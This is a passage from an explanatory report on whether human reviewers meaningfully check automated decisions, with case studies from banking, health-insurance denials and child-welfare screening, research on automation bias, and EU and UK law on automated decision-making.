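Hiring is the only one of these options that preserves the review without making customers wait, but it is the most expensive. If the queue grows, customers soon complain or, with NICS, a sale can go ahead without an answer. Raising the threshold can be sensible if someone checks what the software no longer flags.

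A review can get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten it. If a manager asks for an empty queue by Friday, the reviewers work out which steps they can skip without anyone noticing. They will probably drop phone calls first, because they may have to wait for someone to ring back. The company's protocol still requires the calls, so an outsider who reads it will think the review is thorough.

### U.S. Bank's monthly quota of alerts

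U.S. Bank limited the number of flags instead. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Unlike Masters' program, the bank's monitoring software reviewed transactions after they had happened, looking for signs of money laundering.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, describes how the bank limited its alerts. Each month from 2004, the bank's software scored transactions by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of investigating every transaction above a chosen score, and cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though the bank was growing. It also ran 22 automated rules for particular warning signs, and limited the alerts from the six that usually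 produced the most. In June 2013, one report flagged more than 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, for their wire transfers, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

If each review took half an hour, 57,000 would take 28,500 hours. The bank had 32 investigators in 2012, who together could work about 5,100 hours a month. It would have needed about 178 to finish this one report in a month. No bank would hire that many people to look at a list of mostly innocent transfers, so it had to choose which ones to review. If investigators have time for only 500 alerts, giving them the 500 with the highest scores is reasonable.

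But the bank had evidence that it was missing many cases it should have reported. Its staff sampled alerts that fell just below the cut-off to see whether they deserved a report to FinCEN. By October 2009 they had tested 47 alerts, and 17 led to a report. (The statement gives this as 26 percent, but it is 36 percent.) In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests told his superior that the share leading to a report had averaged between 30 and 80 percent over the past year for the four rules they tested. Rates this high just below the cut-off show that the bank had set it much too high.

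The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012, mainly because it didn't have enough staff to deal with what they were finding. The employee who prepared the minutes deliberately left this reason out. According to the minutes, most of the customers the tests had identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind this claim.

A new head of anti-money-laundering then ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a threshold score, chosen so that the software would still produce about 500 alerts a month. A threshold chosen this way reflects staffing, even though it appears to reflect risk. An outsider might notice this because the number of alerts stays about the same while transactions increase.

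The bank's investigators may have examined their 500 alerts carefully. Someone who audited their files, as the DEA did at Masters, might have found nothing wrong, because the neglected cases never reached an investigator.

In February 2018 the parent company agreed to pay a total of $613 million to several agencies, according to U.S. Bancorp (2018). The US Department of Justice also charged it with two felonies but agreed to defer the prosecution while the company continued its reforms.

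In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the limits made the monitoring inadequate. He had also received memos describing the staff as "stretched dangerously thin", and the bank's main regulator had repeatedly warned the bank against limiting alerts to suit its staffing. LaFontaine had the information and enough authority to act, as the memos documented, and he was fined personally. The investigators did not control staffing levels, so fining them would have achieved little.

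### Cigna's denials in batches

Health insurers in the United States generally pay only for care that is medically necessary. Many states require a doctor at the insurance company to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") for some low-cost tests and treatments. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs.

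The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal Cigna records and found that the company's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to "click and submit" 50 denials.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If doctors spent five minutes reading each file, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 78 doctors over the two months.

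Cigna had a strong reason not to pay for those hours. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, less than a proper review would have cost, so the plan saved money only if the doctors did almost no review.

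Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. According to its fact sheet, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, and the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. The review happens after treatment, and doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for a refused claim. The treating doctor can appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the mismatches. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that the company describes this as individual review by a physician who receives no more than 50 claims at a time.

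Part of this defence is good. Comparing two codes is a lookup, and if the treating doctor typed the wrong code, resubmitting the claim is a quick fix. But the 94 percent figure isn't evidence about the medical directors, who never saw those claims. Cigna's limit of 50 is also consistent with the former doctor's account. Cigna and the former doctor disagree about whether anyone reads the 50 claims, and Cigna doesn't say in its fact sheet how long a medical director spends on each one.

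Cigna adds that it based PxDx largely on processes used by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. ProPublica notes that the government's system rejects wrongly coded claims but, unlike PxDx, doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. The codes can show that a claim doesn't fit the list, but not whether the patient needed the test, because that depends on the patient.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test because his own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his records and decided that he had needed it. One case doesn't show how often PxDx was wrong, but a doctor who read his file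 at the start would have seen both the symptom and the result.

Hurried reviewers tend to choose whichever outcome takes less work. At Masters, releasing an order was easy and kept the customer happy, while reporting it meant paperwork and a lost sale, so the errors were mostly orders released that should have been reported. With PxDx, a doctor could deny a claim in one click but would have had to open the file to pay it, so a hurried doctor would wrongly deny claims.

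Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, the plans had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge had to assume at this stage that most of the patients' claims were true, so he didn't decide whether Cigna's doctors had read the files.

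Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, could not sue over PxDx itself. Cigna produced evidence that it sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none for their claims, and the three patients had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually can't see how an insurer reached its decision, and these three were apparently wrong to think Cigna had used PxDx to deny their claims.

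Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an algorithm. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still taking depositions in August 2026, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Laws that require a clinician's own decision

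When Cigna's doctors were signing the denials, section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patients argue that Cigna broke this law by letting PxDx decide. But a licensed physician signed each denial, so an insurer could argue that it had complied.

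California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, makes that argument harder to defend. It forbids any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Cigna insists that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, but this would probably not help it here, because PxDx is clearly a software tool. The law also covers reviews after treatment.

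Other states have since passed their own laws, which vary in strength. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making all or part of a decision to refuse care as unnecessary. In Nebraska, since January 2026, an AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for such a refusal, so an insurer might comply by adding a quick signature. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, may come closest to banning batch denials. A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

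States generally can't apply these laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, which come under federal law. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in such plans.

None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per doctor. If the law requires reviews that would take 25,000 hours of reading and an insurer's doctors have only 1,000 hours, the insurer can hire more doctors, go back to paying small claims without review, or have its doctors open each file for a few seconds. A regulator would find it difficult to tell those few seconds from a real review without seeing the insurer's records.

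### Signs that nobody is examining the cases

Regulators often start with the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's recommendation. A low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, since doctors who agree with their software 99 percent of the time may do so because the software is good.

Suppose two insurers each have software that recommends 10,000 denials. The first insurer's software is wrong in 100 cases, and its doctors catch all of them. The second insurer's software is wrong in 2,000 cases, and its doctors catch 100 of them. Both have an override rate of 1 percent, but the second insurer has wrongly refused 1,900 patients.

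Appeals might not reveal the difference either. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5 percent of the 1,900 patients appealed and all of them won, the second insurer would reverse 95 of its 9,900 denials, or about 1 percent. It could then cite that as proof that its doctors were nearly always right. A better test would be to have independent doctors read 100 randomly chosen upheld denials from each insurer. They would find about 19 mistakes at the second insurer and none at the first.

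A high share of *successful* appeals is more worrying, but still hard to interpret. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for appeals against some of its refusals to approve treatment in advance. Advance approval is a different process from PxDx, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

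A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. At Masters, the software recommended holding each flagged order, so every unexamined release was an override. An inspector who looked only at the rate might have thought the staff were exercising independent judgment.

The time per case is more useful, especially if the inspector first works out how long the required steps must take. A reviewer can't phone a pharmacy or read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A short review can be adequate, since a reviewer can dismiss an obvious duplicate almost at once. But difficult cases should take longer than easy ones, and if they all take about the same time, the reviewer probably isn't distinguishing between them.

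An inspector should also look for evidence that the reviewer gathered beyond the flag. If a note on a large opioid order reads "customer explained increase", the reviewer may not have checked anything. If it names a nursing home, the number of residents and the person who confirmed it, someone has looked into the order, and the inspector can phone the home to verify the details. This evidence is harder to fake than time spent on a case, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

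Finally, the inspector can ask what happened to employees who stopped a transaction. The Walgreens pharmacist Jaeger said his manager had threatened to write him up after he refused a prescription. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. If a company's records from the past year contain many complaints about slow reviewers and none about a reviewer who missed something, its staff have probably learned to clear cases quickly.

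## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

A reviewer who reads every file can still approve the machine's mistakes. How often this happens is hard to measure because companies rarely know which of their system's recommendations were wrong. Some researchers therefore build a system with a known fault and watch professionals use it. Others give a randomly chosen half of a group more freedom to depart from the machine's recommendations, or study a real system that broke.

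### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would resist an AI that discriminated. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the study.

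The researchers first had more than 500 members of the public play applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to use age, education, income and an interview score to predict who would do well. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

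Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, either alone or with advice from a fair AI or a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but neither had much influence. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, though this was enough to change who got the job or the loan. On their own, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

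Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The label fits, because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations. However, they didn't resist the biased AI more than the fair one, as a good reviewer would have.

One reason may be that participants had nothing to check the AI's advice against, because the researchers deliberately showed them the same details they had given the AI. In follow-up interviews, participants thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's individual circumstances, but the researchers had given them no information about those circumstances. A real recruiter could get such information by phoning a former employer.

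It is also debatable whether the generic AI was making mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the generic lending model was right 91.7 percent of the time and the fair one 84.5 percent, so a professional who rejected the generic model's advice out of fairness could expect to lose money. Hiring has no formula for the right decision, and as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, it is hard to show that a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer without knowing what the reviewer should have decided.

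A later experiment found a much stronger effect. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with or without a simulated AI. The biased versions of the AI had racial preferences similar to those measured in real systems, including language models. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. Those with a biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. The CVs were of similar quality, so participants had little other reason to prefer one candidate, whereas Gaudeul's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores. People may rely on a machine most when the options seem about equally good.

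### Lenders who could move the machine's number

Companies that sell goods to other companies often let them pay later, which makes the seller a lender. Many of these sellers buy credit scores from Credit2B, whose software also recommends how much credit to give each customer. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran an experiment with Credit2B on 428 of these lenders. In December 2018, a randomly chosen half got an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended amount to reflect their own knowledge.

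Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. Almost all of the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms that were on social media. Public sources already gave the software enough information about those firms.

The lenders' notes on their customers suggest what information the lenders had that the software lacked. One customer promised to pay eventually, because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go". This is weak evidence about a firm's finances, but it may be the best available if the firm publishes nothing.

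When many lenders were competing for the same borrower, those with the slider saw more late payments than those without it. But their total orders also grew much more, so they may have knowingly accepted riskier customers to win sales. Costello and colleagues suggest that people weigh several goals, while the software was trained to predict only late payment. Accepting riskier customers may be sensible for a lender, which, unlike a gun dealer, bears the loss from a bad sale itself.

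The experiment was short. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, though less easily, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less rather than comparing people with a machine.

*Rise of the Machines*, a study of American car loans, compared people with an algorithm more directly. A large lender randomly assigned applications to its human underwriters or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

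This casts doubt on the common idea that machines should handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. The two lending experiments may still be consistent, because cases can be hard in different ways. A complex car loan requires combining many figures, which suits an algorithm. A private firm with no public presence has hardly any figures to combine, and a person who has dealt with the owner has information the algorithm lacks.

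Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) support this explanation in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made all the lender's decisions until 2020, and then an AI made them until mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations. They add more profit to those recommendations when they use more "soft" information, such as a referral or the owner's explanation for a lawsuit, and less when they have conflicting interests or too much to think about. The researchers did not assign these conditions at random, so other features of the loans might explain part of the result.

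Instructions to reviewers can also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The European experiment's warning that the AI might discriminate had no such effect. It didn't explain when to depart from the AI's recommendations, and some of the professionals later asked for that guidance.

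### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Results vary so much that either side can find a study to support it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together.

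On average, people with an AI did considerably better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows studies with different scales to be averaged together. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 puts the average assisted person ahead of about 74 percent of unassisted people.

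The first figure is useful to a bank whose loan officers currently work unaided. The second is useful to a bank that already has a good model and is deciding whether to add a reviewer, and it gives little reason to expect an improvement.

The average also combines two opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments on detecting fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 55 percent accurate, and together they were 69 percent accurate. In classifying bird photographs, an AI was also 73 percent accurate, but people were 81 percent accurate, and together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

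A reviewer's errors matter more as the machine improves. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but also overturns 3 percent of its correct recommendations.

| Machine right before review | Errors the reviewer fixes | Right answers the reviewer spoils | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 135 | 22 | 843 |
| 900 | 50 | 27 | 923 |
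| 980 | 10 | 29 | 961 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows but lowers accuracy in the last one. Review increases accuracy only if *c* × (1 − *a*) is greater than *f* × *a*, where *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of right answers overturned. This reviewer breaks even when the machine is right about 94 percent of the time. If the machine were right 98 percent of the time, the reviewer could overturn no more than about 1 percent of its correct answers without lowering accuracy.

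The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. If selling a gun to a dangerous buyer is 100 times worse than turning away a harmless one, a reviewer who refuses many harmless buyers could still be worth having.

In the meta-analysis, explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no significant difference, though many designers have hoped such features would help reviewers find errors. Most of the experiments took place on researchers' own platforms, where participants usually couldn't leave the screen to make a phone call, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. As machines get better at a task, more workplaces will resemble the hotel-review case, unless the reviewer has information the machine lacks.

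### When a hotline's scores were wrong

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, computed from county records, that estimates how likely the child is to come to the authorities' attention again or to be removed from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

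The county later discovered that some of the database queries behind the score had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the workers' decisions with both scores. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

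The workers had two sources of information that the faulty score lacked. They had the call itself, in which a teacher or a neighbour described what was happening to the child, and they had the family's record. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated inputs included a family's child-welfare history, which workers could read correctly in the county's own system. A worker might see a score computed as if the family had no history, next to a file that listed several earlier reports.

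The fault was usually mild, and the correct score was only an estimate. The study therefore shows that workers noticed when a score didn't fit the file, but not that this made the children safer.

In a later trial, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured this among teams of social workers in Colorado, who met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 cases. For a random selection of the families, the team could look at a similar score but was free to ignore it.

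Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of reports. They did not simply investigate the reports with the highest scores. Their notes suggest they no longer had to search through a family's past because they had the score, so they talked more about what had recently changed at home. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including ones where the workers had said they were unsure.

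Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is weaker evidence than the hospital result, because no county would let an algorithm decide by itself, so the researchers had to model the outcome. But it fits the pattern in the meta-analysis. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they could consider whether an investigation would help, not just the danger to the child that the score estimated.

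### Overrides that did harm

An override can also replace a good recommendation with a bad one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. It estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges apparently made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic details.

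Overrides can also make decisions less equal. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research which found that the gap in jailing between black and white defendants widened after judges began to receive pretrial risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was black. Even a neutral score could have had this effect, because the inequality came from judges' decisions about when to ignore it.

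In Allegheny County, giving child-welfare workers the score did not significantly change racial gaps. In a Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated black children with low scores at unusually high rates, and teams with the score investigated fewer of them. Grimon and Mills treat the Colorado result with caution because only 4 percent of the children in the trial were black.

A reviewer can also do no harm while catching few mistakes. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI with advice from an AI and a banker who had the final say (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*). The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. Customers didn't seem to think the banker had improved the advice, and mostly found it more appealing because a person had taken part. A company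 could therefore gain its customers' trust by adding a reviewer, even one who finds no errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to end up near it, which psychologists call anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on oversight, lists it among the biases that make people agree with an AI. For example, a loan officer who would have lent a customer $6,000 may settle on $9,000 after seeing a recommendation of $10,000. She may have read the whole file carefully, but only to look for reasons why $10,000 might be wrong.

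People catch a mistaken recommendation more easily when it errs in a direction they already distrust. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that were sometimes wrong because of human error. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

People also miss errors because they are rare. If a system is wrong once in 500 cases, a reviewer who handles 100 cases a day will see one error per five-day week on average, and the other 499 checks will find nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out a series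 of steps and ask for permission along the way, seem to have the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep getting these requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

Reviewers also lose skill if the machine does nearly all the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the system improves, so they are less prepared when it fails.

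Time pressure is easier to fix, since an employer can allow more minutes for each case. Older studies found that people may rely more on a machine when they are hurried or their task is complex. But the Colorado teams had only minutes for each report and still made better decisions with the score than without it, because it saved them some reading. The result probably depends on whether the employer lets reviewers use the saved time for checking or gives them more cases.

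Extra time does little to help a reviewer who has no independent information. The professionals in the European experiment could have studied their 12 pairs for longer without finding any information that the AI didn't have. Language models make this problem worse, because they often write the account that the reviewer reads. If a model summarises a patient's file for a pharmacist and leaves out a drug allergy, the summary still reads well, and the pharmacist will discover the omission only by opening the file.

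Research on language models suggests that people often judge a model's text by its surface. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users have taken a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code which passes its tests is correct. These assumptions are usually reasonable, but the agent wrote the plan and sometimes the tests.

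Finally, a reviewer may suspect an error and let it through for fear of blame. A loan officer who follows the model can point to it if it is wrong, but if she approves a customer it rejected and the customer defaults, the decision is plainly hers. There is little direct evidence on this, but 13 of the European professionals were interviewed, and they saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted.

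De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which being answerable to someone reduced automation bias. The effect may depend on what people have to justify. A reviewer who has to defend every decision has a reason to check them all, but one who has to defend only overrides can avoid having to defend anything by never overriding the machine. The Allegheny rule for the highest scores required workers to defend only overrides, since they could follow the recommendation without asking anyone. They overrode wrong scores anyway, perhaps because they had a file they could show the supervisor.

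### When a reviewer is likely to catch an error

A reviewer is most likely to catch a machine's mistake when their normal work turns up a fact that the machine didn't use and that contradicts its answer. The hotline workers, for example, already had the file open. A pharmacist who has time to phone the prescriber about an early refill is in a similar position. A second employee who looks at the same risk score and the same list of prescriptions is much less likely to catch the mistake, however conscientious.

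Which cases a company sends to people also matters. A lender that refers its riskiest applicants to staff may be sending staff the cases that an algorithm assesses more accurately than they do. The lending studies suggest referring applicants about whom the model has little data, even if their risk scores look ordinary. The software must then report how much data it has on each applicant as well as the risk score.

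Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. The European professionals complained that they had no way of knowing whether they or the AI had chosen well. A lender learns within months which customers paid late, so its staff can discover that their hunches about restaurant owners, for example, don't predict late payment. A gun dealer who refuses a nervous customer almost never learns whether the customer was dangerous, and so can trust a bad instinct for an entire career.

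None of these experiments involved gun dealers or pharmacists, so applying them to those trades takes some guesswork. A dealer who watches a straw purchase at the counter has evidence that NICS never receives. If the shop moved the final approval to an employee who sees only the completed form and the word "proceed", that employee would have no more information to judge by than the European professionals did.

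## What the law counts as a human decision

An employee who approves a gun sale after seeing only a completed form and the word "proceed" has formally made a decision. Legislators and courts have had to say when this is enough, and their concerns differ. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes by itself. German administrative law lets a machine decide only where an official would have had no discretion. The US Supreme Court, in a case about licences to carry guns, objected to officials having too much discretion.

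### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

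The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in Article 22, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European regulators tried to close it in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

Companies can also try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by dividing the work between them. A lender turned down a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96 percent, according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights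 secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies if there is a decision, a machine alone produces it, and it significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating someone's probability of repaying a loan. SCHUFA plainly did that automatically. The effect was significant because, as a German court had found, a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the credit bureau has already made an automated decision by producing it.

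The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank had made a decision, OQ could have asked only the bank to explain it, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used their data, and that a copy of the formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the details to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

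Genicot welcomes the SCHUFA ruling but points out that the same score can count as a decision or only as information, depending on how the bank that buys it uses it. This is a problem for credit bureaus, which have to tell people about automated decisions before they know how their customers will use the scores. The NarxCare scores that American pharmacists see would raise the same problem if EU law applied to them. A score would count as a decision in a pharmacy that refused nearly everyone who scored above 650, despite the notice on each report, but not in a pharmacy that phoned the prescriber.

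The ruling also depends on how often lenders follow a score. Like an override rate, that rate can be the same for a lender that examines every file and one that never opens them.

### Uber's blocked drivers

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns permission to work. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the software blocked the drivers permanently. The complaints came from 171 drivers in France, but the Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

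The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case. Uber has appealed. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

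A policy of human review may not be enough for the law to count a decision as human. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the regulator's view that a review must be effective and able to change the outcome. A Dutch appeal court had taken a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said members of its risk team had examined the evidence, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

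The French drivers first complained in 2020, and the regulator fined Uber in August 2026. The regulator had examined the practice for the years 2018 to 2022, and Uber had stopped it before the fine. A driver who lost several months' income in 2019 gets nothing from the fine.

### What makes involvement meaningful

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK no longer prohibits most such decisions, but a company that makes one must tell the person about it, let them object to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

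Decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as medical records, face stricter limits. An insurer that wanted software alone to refuse claims on medical grounds would need either the customer's explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

The draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) explains what the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers meaningful human review of automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should look at the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, and have the authority to alter it. They should also understand the system's limits and consider the data behind its answer. The ICO expects this for every decision and wants companies to record what the reviewer did.

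| Arrangement | Is it meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft? |
|---|---|
| A manager reads an employee's attendance record before issuing a warning that software suggested | Yes (the ICO's own example) |
| A doctor refuses 50 claims with one click, without opening the files | No, because the doctor hasn't considered the data |
| Staff check 5 percent of approvals before they take effect | Not for the other 95 percent |
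| An analyst chooses the threshold for a fraud score | No, because the analyst acts before there is a case |
| A clerk types in the applicant's details and software decides | No |
| An officer hears appeals from people whose accounts software has closed | No, because it comes too late, though it may meet the duty to offer human intervention |

The draft also says that software isn't making a decision if it only applies a rule set by a human. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A till that compares a birth date with today's date also seems only to apply a rule, whereas a till that estimates age from a face is evaluating the customer. This is close to the difference between database verification and algorithmic judgement.

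However, a lookup can do as much harm as a score. Suppose a British authority's software refuses a permit to anyone with a certain conviction, and it matches an applicant to the record of someone with the same name. If the software has only applied a rule, the applicant may have no right under these Articles to ask for human intervention. She could still use her separate right to have inaccurate data corrected, but someone would first have to tell her that wrong data had caused the refusal.

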